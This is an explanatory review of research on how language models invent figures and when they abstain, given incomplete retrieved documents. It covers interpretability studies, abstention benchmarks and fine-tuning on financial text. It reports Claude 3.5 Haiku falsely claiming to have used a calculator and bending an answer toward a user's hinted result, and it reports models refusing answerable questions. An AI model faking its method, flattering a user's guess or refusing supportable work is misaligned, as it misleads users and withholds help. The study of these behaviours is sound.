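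When a figure is missing, digit bias affects which number the model invents more than whether it invents one. Many economic records follow Benford's law, so favouring 1 as the first digit is a reasonable way to guess an unknown revenue. It also helps the guess look normal, because invented revenues that follow the law start with 1 about three times as often as with 4, just as genuine ones do.

The model may also settle on the exact digits of $48.6 million late in another sense, only as it writes them. Piskorz and colleagues trained probes to predict a model's coming number from its activations. The probes were less accurate for the greedy output than for the mean or median of the model's possible answers. The researchers suggest that this is because the greedy output is a by-product of writing one digit at a time.

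A model can also state a number with no sign of a calculation behind it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) traces how internal features, which are components with a recognizable subject, lead to each word of Claude 3.5 Haiku's output. One problem needed cos(23423), which the model cannot work out directly. The model claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and gave a number. The trace showed no real calculation, although the method could have missed one. In another version, the user mentioned getting 4 when working the problem out by hand. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the model gave the cosine as 0.8, the value that produces 4. Here the researchers also suppressed the features for 4 and 5, and the model's answer for the cosine moved away from 0.8. If an analyst mentions expecting revenue of about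 $50 million, a model could plausibly give a figure to match.

### Copying from the documents or recalling from the weights

RAG systems make things up even when the retrieved documents contain the right answer. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause in Llama 2 7B, using a dataset in which people had marked the hallucinations in responses to retrieved text. They defined two scores.

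- The external context score belongs to an attention head. Take the 10 percent of context tokens to which the head attends most, average their final vectors, and find the cosine similarity between this average and the vector of the token being written. A high score means that the output is close in meaning to what the head picked out.
- The parametric knowledge score belongs to a feed-forward layer. Apply the logit lens just before and just after the layer, and measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities (the Jensen–Shannon divergence). A high score means that the layer changed the prediction a lot.

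Of the model's 1,024 heads, 1,006 had higher context scores in truthful responses than in hallucinated ones. The heads with the largest differences tended to be copying heads, whose weights pass on the tokens they attend to, though the correlation was a moderate 0.41. Later feed-forward layers had higher knowledge scores in hallucinated responses. The heads had usually attended to the right text, but the model then lost the information while generating the answer.

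To predict hallucination, Sun and colleagues add up the knowledge scores of the relevant layers, subtract the context scores of the copying heads, and fit the weights by regression. They report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated response scores higher than a randomly chosen truthful one; guessing gives 0.5. The better version of their method reached 0.75 on Llama 2 7B and 0.82 on the 13B model, compared with 0.73 and 0.81 for the best rival on each. The scores help predict hallucination, but not reliably enough to vet a dose or a revenue figure.

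They also added noise to the copying heads and, separately, amplified the late feed-forward layers. Each change affected the model's predictions of truthful responses more than the same change to other heads or layers. When they instead strengthened the copying heads and damped the feed-forward layers during generation, the model hallucinated somewhat less, as judged by GPT-4o.

*ReDeEP* deliberately covers only cases where the retrieved text is accurate and relevant. The Northmere chunks contain no revenue figure, so stronger copying heads cannot supply one and might put another number from the chunks after the dollar sign. The scores are also averages over a whole response, so one invented figure could go unnoticed in an answer that otherwise follows the documents.

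*InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the analyst's situation by computing the same scores on questions about the financial reports of large American companies. In Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, late feed-forward layers again had higher scores in hallucinated responses, but the link with copying heads did not reappear. The detector caught 90 percent of the hallucinated responses, and 36 percent of its alarms were false. It did about as well on responses from GPT-4.1 mini while still using Qwen's activations, so a developer could use it without access to a commercial model's internals. This result also suggests that the scores partly measure how well a response fits the documents, because activity inside Qwen cannot have caused GPT-4.1 mini to hallucinate. The study included no intervention, and its questions have answers in the reports.

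Heavy feed-forward activity can also accompany correct citations. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) compared correct and false citations in long reports that two Llama models wrote from up to 15 documents. Feed-forward layers made larger updates to the residual stream when the citation was correct. Dassen and colleagues conclude that stored knowledge helps when it is combined with attention to the sources. In their illustration, a report gives a daily dose of 100 mg but cites a document that gives 10 mg. They interpret this as the feed-forward layers promoting a remembered dose while attention fails to tie it to its source.

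The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because *FACTUM* measures the size of a layer's update when the model writes a citation number, whereas *ReDeEP* measures how far a layer shifts the predicted words over a whole response. Both findings are correlations. *ReDeEP* also reports lower knowledge scores when the model knew the true answer, so the score can't simply measure how much the model recalls. Strong feed-forward activity therefore doesn't prove that a figure is invented.

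Two other studies examine what makes a model rely on its weights rather than its context. *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge* (2026) suggests that flattening a table into a string of tokens weakens its structure and may let stored knowledge dominate. This matters for revenue figures, which usually appear in tables. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) trained a model to copy from its context. By the paper's internal measures, the trained model relied less on parametric knowledge than the original and drew on the context earlier in its response. Training can therefore change how much a model relies on each source, but the model must still produce some response when the context contains nothing to copy.

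### A signal for familiar names

A model has to begin abstaining before it commits to a figure, so it matters whether its activations already indicate that it lacks the knowledge. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a signal in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's activations into many components, only a few of them active at once. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got all of them wrong. Some components were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four types of entity. For example, "Michael Jordan" activated a component for known names, while the misspelled "Michael Joordan" activated one for unknown names.

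Ferrando and colleagues then boosted the unknown-entity component in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, and the model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing that component from the weights greatly reduced refusals. Boosting the known-entity component reduced refusals only slightly on average, but could make the model invent facts about a player who did not exist. The unknown-entity component also reduced attention to the name in later heads that normally retrieve facts about the entity. The effects were weaker in the 9B model.

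The Anthropic study found a similar circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks something. Features for known names and known answers suppress this group, so the model answers. When the researchers asked which sport is played by Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the model replied that it could find no record of him. When they turned up the known-answer features, it named an apparently random sport. Other interventions fitted this account less well. Turning up the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the same question about Michael Jordan, and many effects appeared only at strengths far above normal. The researchers think they have found only part of the mechanism.

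A signal of this kind does not guarantee an abstention. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four Polish models about famous, obscure and invented people and places. Simple measures of the models' activations separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, even in the smallest model. Yet in 2,520 answers about athletes, a third of whom did not exist, the models declined twice and hedged once. A model also needs a link between the signal and refusal. The components that Ferrando and colleagues found already exist in Gemma's base model, and Gemma's developers had added examples of refusal to its later training. The researchers infer that this training put an existing signal to a new use. If so, domain examples that never include a refusal would not help create that link.

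### When the name is familiar and the number is not

Professional questions are often about familiar things. A model has probably read a great deal about a common drug or a large company without learning the dose for one group of patients or the revenue for one quarter. The signal for a familiar name would then switch off the default refusal when the model should abstain.

This happened when Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. Several known-name and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and were inhibiting the "can't answer" group. When the researchers suppressed these known-name and known-answer features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked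 the same question about a less famous researcher. This is one example, but it includes an intervention, and it matches the case of a known company with an unknown figure.

Brzezinka's larger-scale measurements support the same conclusion. Among athletes whom the models recognized, the measures that had identified familiar names were poor at telling correct answers from invented ones. Sampling five answers and checking whether they agreed worked better, with an AUC of up to 0.87. Under strict marking, the largest model gave fully correct answers about only 19 of 42 famous athletes, although it recognized their names almost perfectly. Ferrando and colleagues did find a separate component that predicted errors with an AUC of 0.73, though they showed only a correlation. In ordinary text, this component responds to phrases such as "His condition was not disclosed", which is close to what an analyst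 would want the model to register about Northmere's revenue.

Models also invent answers more often for some kinds of fact than for others. For some relations, such as a landmark and its country, a single linear formula approximately converts the model's vector for the subject into its vector for the answer. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models about invented subjects across 15 relations. The better the formula fitted a relation, the more often the models invented an answer instead of declining, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. For example, the models readily placed the nonexistent Tedoso Hall in the United States. Lu and colleagues suggest that such a formula makes a plausible answer easy to produce, but they did not intervene to test this, and how concentrated the possible answers are on a few common ones may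 partly explain the pattern. Models also produce typical revenues and standard doses easily, so they may be similarly prone to inventing these figures.

The wording of a question can add to the pressure. Asking for Northmere's revenue implies that the documents give it. *H-Neurons* (2025) identifies neurons associated with hallucination and reports that amplifying them made models more likely to accept false premises and follow misleading contexts. This intervention suggests that some invented answers come from a general tendency to go along with the user. *H-Neurons* did not directly measure how much the neurons for different tasks overlap, as *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) points out, so the case for a single set of hallucination neurons is incomplete.

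The known-entity experiments used questions about names and supplied no documents. Northmere is obscure, so its name alone might leave the default refusal in place, but three retrieved chunks about its growth, rivals and finance chief could make the name seem familiar and switch the refusal off. That would help explain how relevant but insufficient text leads to an invented figure, though it is a conjecture that these experiments do not test.

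### What fine-tuning leaves intact

Fine-tuning could make a model guess more by destroying its internal signal of ignorance, or by disconnecting that signal from what it writes. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) supports the second explanation. After fine-tuning on questions that require combining several facts, a model became much less willing to admit ignorance. Probes of its activations could still detect whether a question was beyond its knowledge, and a few steps of honesty training restored most of its lost willingness to admit ignorance. The probe result is correlational, but the quick recovery came from an intervention, and together they suggest that this fine-tuning made the model readier to answer while leaving its internal signal of ignorance largely intact.

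Fine-tuning may also change models in other ways. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) links training on new facts to altered attention to people's names, and Li and Liu found memorized figures in the output of models fine-tuned on financial text.

None of these experiments covers the analyst's whole problem. Shao and colleagues studied numbers without documents. Tan and colleagues studied financial documents that contained the answers, and did not compare models before and after fine-tuning. Most of the models have 13 billion parameters or fewer, and most tests of familiar names can be answered in a word or a sentence. Current systems are far larger and often reason at length before they answer, which gives them more chances to detect missing information but also more room to justify answering anyway. A direct test would track one model through fine-tuning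 on company reports, delete the revenue figure from half of its test prompts, and measure whether the internal signal of missing information disappears or only stops affecting the answer.

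## Controlled tests of general models given incomplete documents

Judging how fine-tuning affects a model's willingness to admit a gap requires knowing how general models behave without it. Several research teams have given general models documents that lacked the answer and counted how often the models abstained. Joren and colleagues found that models abstained less once they had retrieved text, while Thakur and colleagues found that nearly all models abstained more. The difference comes mostly from the questions and prompts the two teams used.

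### Ordinary questions with incomplete text

Joren and colleagues used questions from three public datasets: 452 from FreshQA, which covers facts that change over time, and 500 each from Musique and HotpotQA, whose answers often depend on combining several passages. Every question had a known answer, so the researchers could mark the responses, but they still had to determine which contexts were sufficient to answer the question.

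Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did this sorting, with written instructions and one worked example. On 115 deliberately difficult pairs of question and context, its labels matched human labels 93 percent of the time. A simpler check, which looks for the known answer in the text, matched them 81 percent of the time. A developer who searches the Northmere chunks for "48.6" would be using this check, which fails when the number refers to something else or the text gives the answer in different words. Gemini labeled the context insufficient for 55.4 percent of the Musique questions, although the dataset itself supplies the passages.

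The models date from 2024. Without documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1 percent of questions, GPT-4o on 34.4 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro on all of them. With documents, these rates fell to 52, 31.2 and 18.6 percent. Part of the fall is expected, because the rates include questions that the documents answered.

More worryingly, Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a smaller open model from Google, gave wrong answers to 10.2 percent of questions without any context and to 66.1 percent with insufficient context. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the context, because the first figure appears to cover all the questions and the second only those with insufficient context, which may well be harder. Even so, a difference of 56 percentage points is hard to attribute to difficulty alone, since a model that abstained on hard questions without documents could have kept abstaining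 when given them.

Models also answered correctly in 35 to 62 percent of the cases with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues think that parametric knowledge explains most of this, but some correct answers remained after they removed every question that the model could answer without documents. They identified several other routes to a correct answer:

- A yes-or-no question gives a guess a 50 percent chance, and a question about which of two bands has more members is nearly as easy.
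- The text may supply one link in a chain of facts while the model remembers the rest. In one example, the passages list the actresses in a film but not the television role the question asks about.
- An ambiguous question may have several possible answers, and the model may pick the one the marker had in mind.
- Gemini may have mislabeled the context, or the marking model may have accepted a wrong answer.

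Few of these methods would help a model supply a missing revenue figure, and a guess is rarely right because there are hundreds of possible values. The success rate for figures should therefore be well below 35 percent unless the model remembers them, though the study does not report results for numerical questions separately.

### Facts that are newer than the documents

When every question in a test has a known answer, a model may answer correctly without support from the documents, which makes it unclear whether it should have abstained. Thakur and colleagues avoided this problem with *DeclineCraft*. Its documents are 2,642 *Minecraft* wiki pages as they stood on 31 March 2025. It includes 700 questions that can be answered from those pages and 300 unanswerable questions about features that appear only in later pages.

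A language model wrote both kinds of question in the same way. It invented a short scenario from the older pages, received a related page and wrote a question that depended on a fact from that page. For an unanswerable question, the related page was created after the cut-off. A second model checked that the older pages did not contain the answer, and the researchers then read all the unanswerable questions and replaced 21 faulty ones.

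The copper horse armor question described earlier shows why these questions are difficult. The retrieved pages give a value for each older kind of armor, and a model can easily give one of these as its answer, much as it might report a rival's revenue as Northmere's.

The researchers also checked whether models had learned the new facts in training. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, whose training data ends in June 2024, scored 19.8 percent on the unanswerable questions from memory, presumably by guessing from older rules of the game. No other model scored higher, so there is no sign that any of them was trained on the later pages.

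The team ran 27 models, 13 of them both with and without a reasoning stage before the answer ("thinking"), which makes 40 configurations. These are the averages:

| | Without retrieval | One retrieval | Repeated retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct abstention on unanswerable questions | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Answerable questions attempted | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

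One retrieval significantly raised correct abstention in 38 of the 40 configurations and significantly lowered it in none. The models also attempted more of the answerable questions, so retrieved text helped them tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones rather than simply making them more cautious. A likely reason is that a model given a list of four armor materials can check that copper is not on it, whereas a model working from memory has nothing to compare the question with.

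An average of 56.4 percent still means that models failed to admit the gap on more than two in five unanswerable questions. Individual models varied enormously:

| Model | Without retrieval | One retrieval | Repeated retrieval | Answerable questions attempted (one retrieval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.0% | 83.3% | 76.0% | 95.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.7% | 73.7% | 66.0% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7% | 71.3% | 66.7% | 95.1% |
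| GPT-5 mini | 43.0% | 70.3% | 52.7% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 2.3% | 36.0% | 19.7% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 8.7% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 99.4% |

(The middle three columns give correct abstention on unanswerable questions. Gemma and Qwen3.5 ran without thinking.)

Gemma 4 31B has the best balance of the two rates, but it also checked the benchmark's questions. It discarded any supposedly unanswerable question that it classified as answerable from the old pages, so it was already inclined to abstain on the unanswerable questions that remained.

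Larger models answered more accurately but were no better at admitting gaps. Across 20 open-weight models, size had a rank correlation of +0.60 with answer accuracy and −0.24 with correct abstention, and the abstention result was not statistically significant. Release date had no significant association with correct abstention across 27 models (−0.16). With so few models, the study could have missed a moderate relationship. It did not include the strongest systems of late 2026, and its closed models are mostly the smaller, cheaper versions in their families. The strongest systems' abstention rates remain an open question, but these results give no reason to assume that newer models will be better.

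### When reasoning replaces doubt with denial

Without retrieval, switching on thinking, which makes a model reason before answering, lowered correct abstention by an average of 14 percentage points across the 13 models that allow it. The drop was significant for eight of them, and none improved significantly.

A little over half of the lost abstentions became premise denials, in which the model said the item did not exist, and the rest became attempted answers. When Thakur and colleagues counted denials as abstentions, the average effect of thinking on abstention changed from a 14-point fall to a 1.9-point rise. Counting denials this way also made newer models look better than older ones, because recent families such as Qwen3.5 often deny that an unfamiliar item exists.

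With one retrieval, thinking made almost no difference on average (a fall of 0.9 points), because gains in some models offset losses in others. The six Qwen3 models gained an average of 11.6 points, while the other seven lost an average of 11.6. Qwen3 8B rose from 35.0 to 63.4 percent, whereas Gemma 4 31B fell from 83.3 to 65.0 percent. So a developer can't predict from the overall average whether thinking will help a particular model admit that a figure is missing.

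### Why searching again leads to more guesses

In the repeated-retrieval condition, the model first judged whether its five chunks were sufficient. If it judged them insufficient, it wrote follow-up queries and received more chunks, for up to two further rounds. Correct abstention fell significantly in 30 of the 40 configurations, and accuracy on answerable questions rose by less than one point.

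GPT-OSS 120B was asked for the distinct archetypes of the "Sulfur Cube", a creature added after the cut-off that has twelve of them. From memory, the model invented three. After one retrieval, it answered that the context did not contain the information. Further searching retrieved a page about the Magma Cube, an older creature, and the model then answered that the two were the same and listed three sizes. A second search for Northmere's revenue could likewise return the revenue of a company with a similar name.

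The amount of text may account for part of the drop. In 11 models that Thakur and colleagues tested with both single and repeated searches, doubling the chunks from a single search lowered average correct abstention from 56.8 to 51.7 percent, and repeated searches lowered it to 44.9 percent. Rewriting the query and reordering the results by relevance also lowered the average, from 54.7 to 49.8 percent across 12 models, although few of the individual differences were significant. Plain keyword search, the crudest method, produced the most abstention, at 59.4 percent.

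Background details in the question also affect whether models abstain correctly. Each *DeclineCraft* question opens with a scenario, such as a player riding a horse across the plains, which draws familiar pages into the search results. Removing the scenarios raised correct abstention in all ten models tested, from an average of 50.9 to 57.4 percent. Professionals often include such details, so a benchmark made of questions without them may overestimate how often a model will abstain in professional use.

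In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, and let the models decide when to search, up to ten times per question. The unanswerable questions concerned the future or unsolved problems, rested on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), or were ambiguous ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). With search, average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5 to 68.8 percent, while abstention on unanswerable ones fell from 54.7 to 47.7 percent.

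Much of that fall came from Hermes3 3B, a very small model, which dropped from 60.8 to 27.5 percent. The other eight fell by an average of only 2.5 points, and Kimi-K2 rose slightly. For most of these models, the option to search modestly harmed abstention.

Xie and colleagues had a language model sort the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated that no answer was available. Only 13 to 22 percent indicated that no answer was available. Six models abstained on 89 to 99 percent of the questions when every retrieved document was of this kind, and on 16 to 20 percent when every document seemed to support an answer.

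These groups contain different questions, so the gap does not prove that the documents caused the abstentions. The team also added artificial documents to the collection, stating that an answer was missing, but average abstention rose by only 3.6 points. The team suggests that the search ranked these documents too low or that ordinary documents outnumbered them. Such text is understandably scarce. Northmere will not write "this document omits our total revenue" in a press release, so a model has to infer the omission.

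### Passages that only resemble the answer

Retrieval can also make a model refuse questions it could have answered. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) first asked models simple factual questions many times without documents, to find out which answers the models knew. They then supplied ten passages, none containing the answer. They call these passages irrelevant, but chose them for their similarity to the question in wording and meaning, so the passages are more like the Northmere chunks than like random text.

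On questions that it knew, Qwen2.5 7B changed as follows:

| Response to a question the model knew | No passages | Ten passages without the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.3% | 14.5% |
| Wrong | 21.7% | 50.0% |
| Refused | 0% | 35.5% |

(The figures for correct responses follow from the other two rows.)

The passages therefore caused both over-abstention and more wrong answers. The published rates imply that refusals on questions the model did not know rose from about 5 to about 37 percent, almost the same rate as on questions it did know. The model seems to have reacted to the unhelpful passages without considering what it could remember. When one of the ten passages contained the answer, the model answered every question and got 86 percent right.

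Zhou and colleagues also conclude that unhelpful passages worsen calibration. They measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. When they estimated confidence from agreement among 16 sampled answers to English questions, the score rose from 0.127 without passages to 0.192 with ten unhelpful ones. It fell to 0.026 when one passage held the answer.

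Other results are less clear. On Chinese questions, the agreement-based score hardly moved (0.250 to 0.261). When models stated their confidence in words or numbers, the score often improved, in one English test from 0.445 to 0.139. The Brier score isn't a pure measure of calibration, because it also depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. At least for some models, checking whether repeated answers agree seems to become a less reliable way to spot errors when the documents merely resemble the answer. This matters for the earlier idea of running a question several times to expose an invented revenue figure.

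### Why the experiments disagree

Here are the abstention rates side by side:

| Experiment | Questions counted | Abstained without documents | Abstained with documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joren and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ordinary questions, some with the answer in the text | 84.1% | 52% |
| Joren and colleagues, GPT-4o | The same | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Xie and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B | Unknowable, false or ambiguous | 52.0% | 48.5% |
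| Thakur and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B | Facts newer than the documents | 17.7% | 73.7% |
| Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | Simple facts, with no answer in the text | 2.7% | 36.3% |

The difference in results must be due largely to how the researchers set up the tests. The models also differ in age, since Joren and colleagues used models from 2024 and most of those in *DeclineCraft* are newer. But age can't explain why retrieval slightly lowered the abstention rate of Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, in one experiment and quadrupled it in another.

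The largest difference is in how often models abstained without documents. An abstention rate of 84 percent has much more room to fall than one of 18 percent, and less room to rise. Without documents, models answered *Minecraft* questions freely, perhaps because the game is so familiar. Similarly, in the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku described earlier, a familiar name could suppress the default refusal. Musique questions, which require combining several obscure facts, seem to have made models more likely to abstain until the documents supplied some of those facts.

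The usefulness of retrieved text also depends on the type of question. For an ordinary question, the text often contains all or part of the answer, and fewer abstentions are then a good thing. A *DeclineCraft* page can reveal a gap by listing every kind of armor except the one in the question. Search results can do little for an ambiguous question, because the problem is its wording. If the search finds the population, history and government of one Georgia, the model is less likely to ask which Georgia the user meant.

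The prompts also differed in how strongly they encouraged refusal. Joren and colleagues asked for an accurate and concise answer based only on the search results, and gave an example that ended in an answer. Thakur and colleagues told models that they must refuse if neither the context nor their own knowledge contained the answer, and supplied the sentence "The provided context does not contain the answer." Their prompt for the condition without retrieval offered "I do not know the answer" instead. A model can check the first sentence against the context, but the second requires it to judge its own memory. Some of the rise in *DeclineCraft* may therefore come from this change of wording.

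Scoring explains the least, because the *DeclineCraft* average still rose with one retrieval, from 49.5 to 70.2 percent, when denials were counted as abstentions. This increase was about half the one under the strict rule. Xie and colleagues counted any response pointing out that a question is unanswerable as an abstention. This broad definition suits questions with false premises and partly accounts for the higher starting rate they reported.

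So retrieval can make a model either more or less likely to abstain. It could lead a model to guess about an obscure company like Northmere when it would otherwise have abstained. The same model might guess from memory about a famous company's new product, and abstain only after seeing a product list that omits it.

### Telling the model to admit the gap

Thakur and colleagues tried a clear instruction, which requires no training. On a sample of their questions, they told six open-weight models to answer only from the single passage supplied. The models declined 93 to 99 percent of the unanswerable questions, but they also declined 33 to 78 percent of the answerable ones, up from 5 to 19 percent under the usual prompt.

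Many of those extra refusals followed the prompt, which forbade answers from memory. The passage supplied contained the answer for only 46 percent of the answerable questions. A developer building for a hospital or an accounting firm may want such refusals. An assistant that could give the usual dose from memory but cannot find it in the approved documents arguably should report that it cannot find it.

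Gentler prompts had smaller effects. When Xie and colleagues told six models that abstaining was a valid response, average abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 50.2 to 60.2 percent. Adding examples of good abstentions raised it to 63.4 percent. Each change lowered accuracy on answerable questions by less than two points.

Two other benchmarks combine an explicit instruction with documents edited to remove the answer. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite 2,400 contexts from ten datasets so that they no longer supported the original answer but stayed coherent and on topic. Human checkers agreed with the results more than 98 percent of the time. One example asks whether more Dallas commuters went to work by carpool or by public transport in 2009, but the context gives the shares for 2015. The analyst's documents could easily have the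 same problem, with a revenue figure for the wrong quarter.

The prompt told models to use only the context and to answer "unknown" if the context held no information. The benchmark's three tasks also included contradictory and false contexts. Across the three tasks, the 18 models, all released by September 2024, often strayed from the context. As in *DeclineCraft*, bigger models were not reliably better.

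The closest match to the Northmere question comes from Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *LIT-RAGBench*. They wrote questions about fictional companies, products and people so that models could not answer from parametric knowledge. Many of the questions are about prices, salaries or sales. To make questions unanswerable, they removed the chunks containing the evidence and left related chunks that shared keywords with it. They instructed models to answer from the context and to say so when it didn't support an answer.

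Models did fairly well under these conditions. In English, 15 models from 2024 and 2025 handled between 82 and 97 percent of the abstention questions correctly, with GPT-5 at 93 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 at 97 percent. Scores were lower in Japanese, from 60 to 95 percent. There are only 60 such questions, so each is worth 1.7 points and small differences between models mean little. When models failed, they tended to produce details that were plausible in context but unsupported by it.

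Claude Sonnet 4 had the best score, but it also declined 37 percent of the English questions that it had enough evidence to answer, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for GPT-4.1 mini. When the researchers split a large table across several chunks and shuffled them, nearly all the models failed to find the relevant entry, and they often abstained even though the evidence was there. Revenue figures are usually in tables like this, so an abstention does not always mean that the documents lack the number.

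These results set a high baseline for fine-tuning, because a general model from 2025 with a plain instruction may already abstain on nine out of ten questions about an unknown company. If researchers fine-tune a model and change its prompt at the same time, they cannot tell which change made the difference.

### When the documents contain the wrong number

Retrieved text may also contain a number of the right kind that isn't the answer. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) studied how models respond to wrong figures in documents. They assembled 1,294 questions on six subjects, including 249 about drug doses from a reference site that clinicians use. They recorded each model's answer without a document, then gave the model a document in which they had changed the answer. For doses, sports records and numbers in the news, they multiplied the true value by factors from 0.1 to 10.

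When its own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o still gave the document's answer 61 percent of the time. Claude Opus did so 31 percent of the time, and the rates for the other four models were between 40 and 63 percent. These rates cover all six subjects, including names and places, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. A model was more likely to accept a wrong value when it was close to the model's own answer or when the model had low confidence in its own answer.

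One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation in adults. The reference answer is 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. When given a document that said 45 mg, it accepted that figure. When the document gave an implausible figure (3, 12 or 300 mg), it went back to its own incorrect answer of 20 mg and did not admit that it lacked a reliable figure.

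*ClashEval* does not score abstention separately. Any abstentions would fall into its category for responses that match neither the document nor the model's earlier answer, which made up 7 to 26 percent of responses when only the earlier answer was right. Its main lesson for missing figures is that models can accept near misses. A model has no firm prior estimate of Northmere's third-quarter revenue, so little would stop it from using a second-quarter figure of $45 million, which is about the right size and appears in a document about the right company. The analyst would then get a number that does appear in the documents, so a check that only searched the chunks for the digits would pass it.

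## Controlled tests of fine-tuning on domain examples that always contain an answer

A general model given a plain instruction can decline most questions about figures missing from its documents. Answer-only fine-tuning could improve that ability, ruin it or leave it unchanged. In the controlled test closest to the Northmere case, Li and Liu gave models financial texts that discuss a company's results without stating any amounts.

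### Summaries with amounts that the text does not contain

Li and Liu started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open model of 7 billion parameters that already follows instructions, and prepared three sets of training examples:

- 1,000 financial language tasks, in which the model summarizes a text, extracts its key points or lists its risk factors
- 500 questions and answers about accounting and financial concepts
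- 2,000 calculations, such as ratios and growth rates, with known answers

They trained a "language-tuned" model (FT-A in the paper) on the first set alone and a "numeracy-tuned" model (FT-A+B+C) on all three. None of the sets was designed to teach a model when to leave a number out.

Each model then summarized the same 240 texts. Of these, 160 were synthetic and 80 came from 10-K filings, the annual reports that listed American companies submit to their regulator. Half of the texts contained no absolute amounts, although some gave percentages. A detection program flagged summaries with currency amounts that it could not trace to the text. These are the shares it flagged:

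| Texts | Number | Original model | Language-tuned | Numeracy-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without amounts, synthetic | 80 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Without amounts, from filings | 40 | 2.5% | 90.0% | 70.0% |
| **All texts without amounts** | 120 | 0.8% | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| With amounts, synthetic | 80 | 0.0% | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| With amounts, from filings | 40 | 35.0% | 90.0% | 85.0% |

On the 120 texts without amounts, the program flagged one summary from the original model, 116 from the language-tuned model and 108 from the numeracy-tuned model.

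One of the texts was an excerpt from a filing by the chipmaker Nvidia, which says that data-center revenue rose 142 percent in fiscal 2025 but gives no dollar amount. The original model paraphrased the excerpt and kept the 142 percent. The language-tuned model reported company revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13 percent, operating cash flow of USD 1038 million, and a decline in operating income because of higher costs. The numeracy-tuned model also reported revenue of USD 1.3 billion, but with growth of 11 percent, operating cash flow of USD 1011 million, and a 14 percent rise in data-center revenue to USD 1.1 billion. Both tuned models invented the amounts and dropped the one growth figure in the excerpt. An analyst who used such a model on the Northmere press release could get a false revenue figure and lose the genuine 12 percent.

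On an automatic five-point scale, language tuning raised the score for extracting key points from 3.8 to 4.9 and the score for listing risk factors from 3.6 to 4.4. Only the score for summaries fell, from 4.7 to 1.6, mostly because of unsupported figures. Each task had just ten samples. A team that checked only the first two tasks would have thought the training had succeeded.

Weak arithmetic does not explain the invented figures either. The original model almost never added an amount when summarizing a text that contained none, even though it failed to come within 1 percent of the right answer on any of 50 calculation problems. Another model, which Li and Liu trained only on the calculations, came that close on 16 of the 50.

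### The same amounts in unrelated summaries

Each tuned model repeated certain figures across its summaries. "USD 1011 million" appeared in 50 percent of the numeracy-tuned model's summaries and in none of the language-tuned model's. The language-tuned model favored "USD 3.3 billion" (37 percent) and "USD 1033 million" (28 percent). The phrase "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97 percent of the language-tuned summaries and 80 percent of the numeracy-tuned ones. The original model produced none of these. Li and Liu call this *template injection*. In their view, the tuned models have learned what a financial summary usually contains, and they fill each slot with a memorized value regardless of the text they are given.

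The repeated amounts are better evidence for this than the repeated phrase, because "operating cash flow of USD" can introduce a correct figure. All 80 of the language-tuned model's summaries of synthetic texts with amounts contained at least one of the listed patterns, but the program flagged only 47. But an operating cash flow or revenue of USD 1011 million cannot be right for half of 240 unrelated texts.

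Li and Liu do not trace these amounts to particular training examples, so it is less clear that the models memorized them. A tuned model may instead have learned only a general spread of plausible amounts. Because the experiment used greedy decoding, the model would then write the same number wherever the text gave no better indication of the amount. The recurring amounts, which include 1011, 1033, 1038, 1111 and 138 million, look more like numbers assembled digit by digit than entries from a set of accounts. This explanation is a conjecture, but it is easy to test because the scripts that generated the training data are public.

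Li and Liu suggest a filter that catches known templates. If the model has learned a spread of amounts, however, a system that samples its output would produce many different invented figures, and the filter would miss most of them. Even with greedy decoding, 33 of the numeracy-tuned summaries contained no listed pattern, and the program flagged 16 of those for untraceable amounts.

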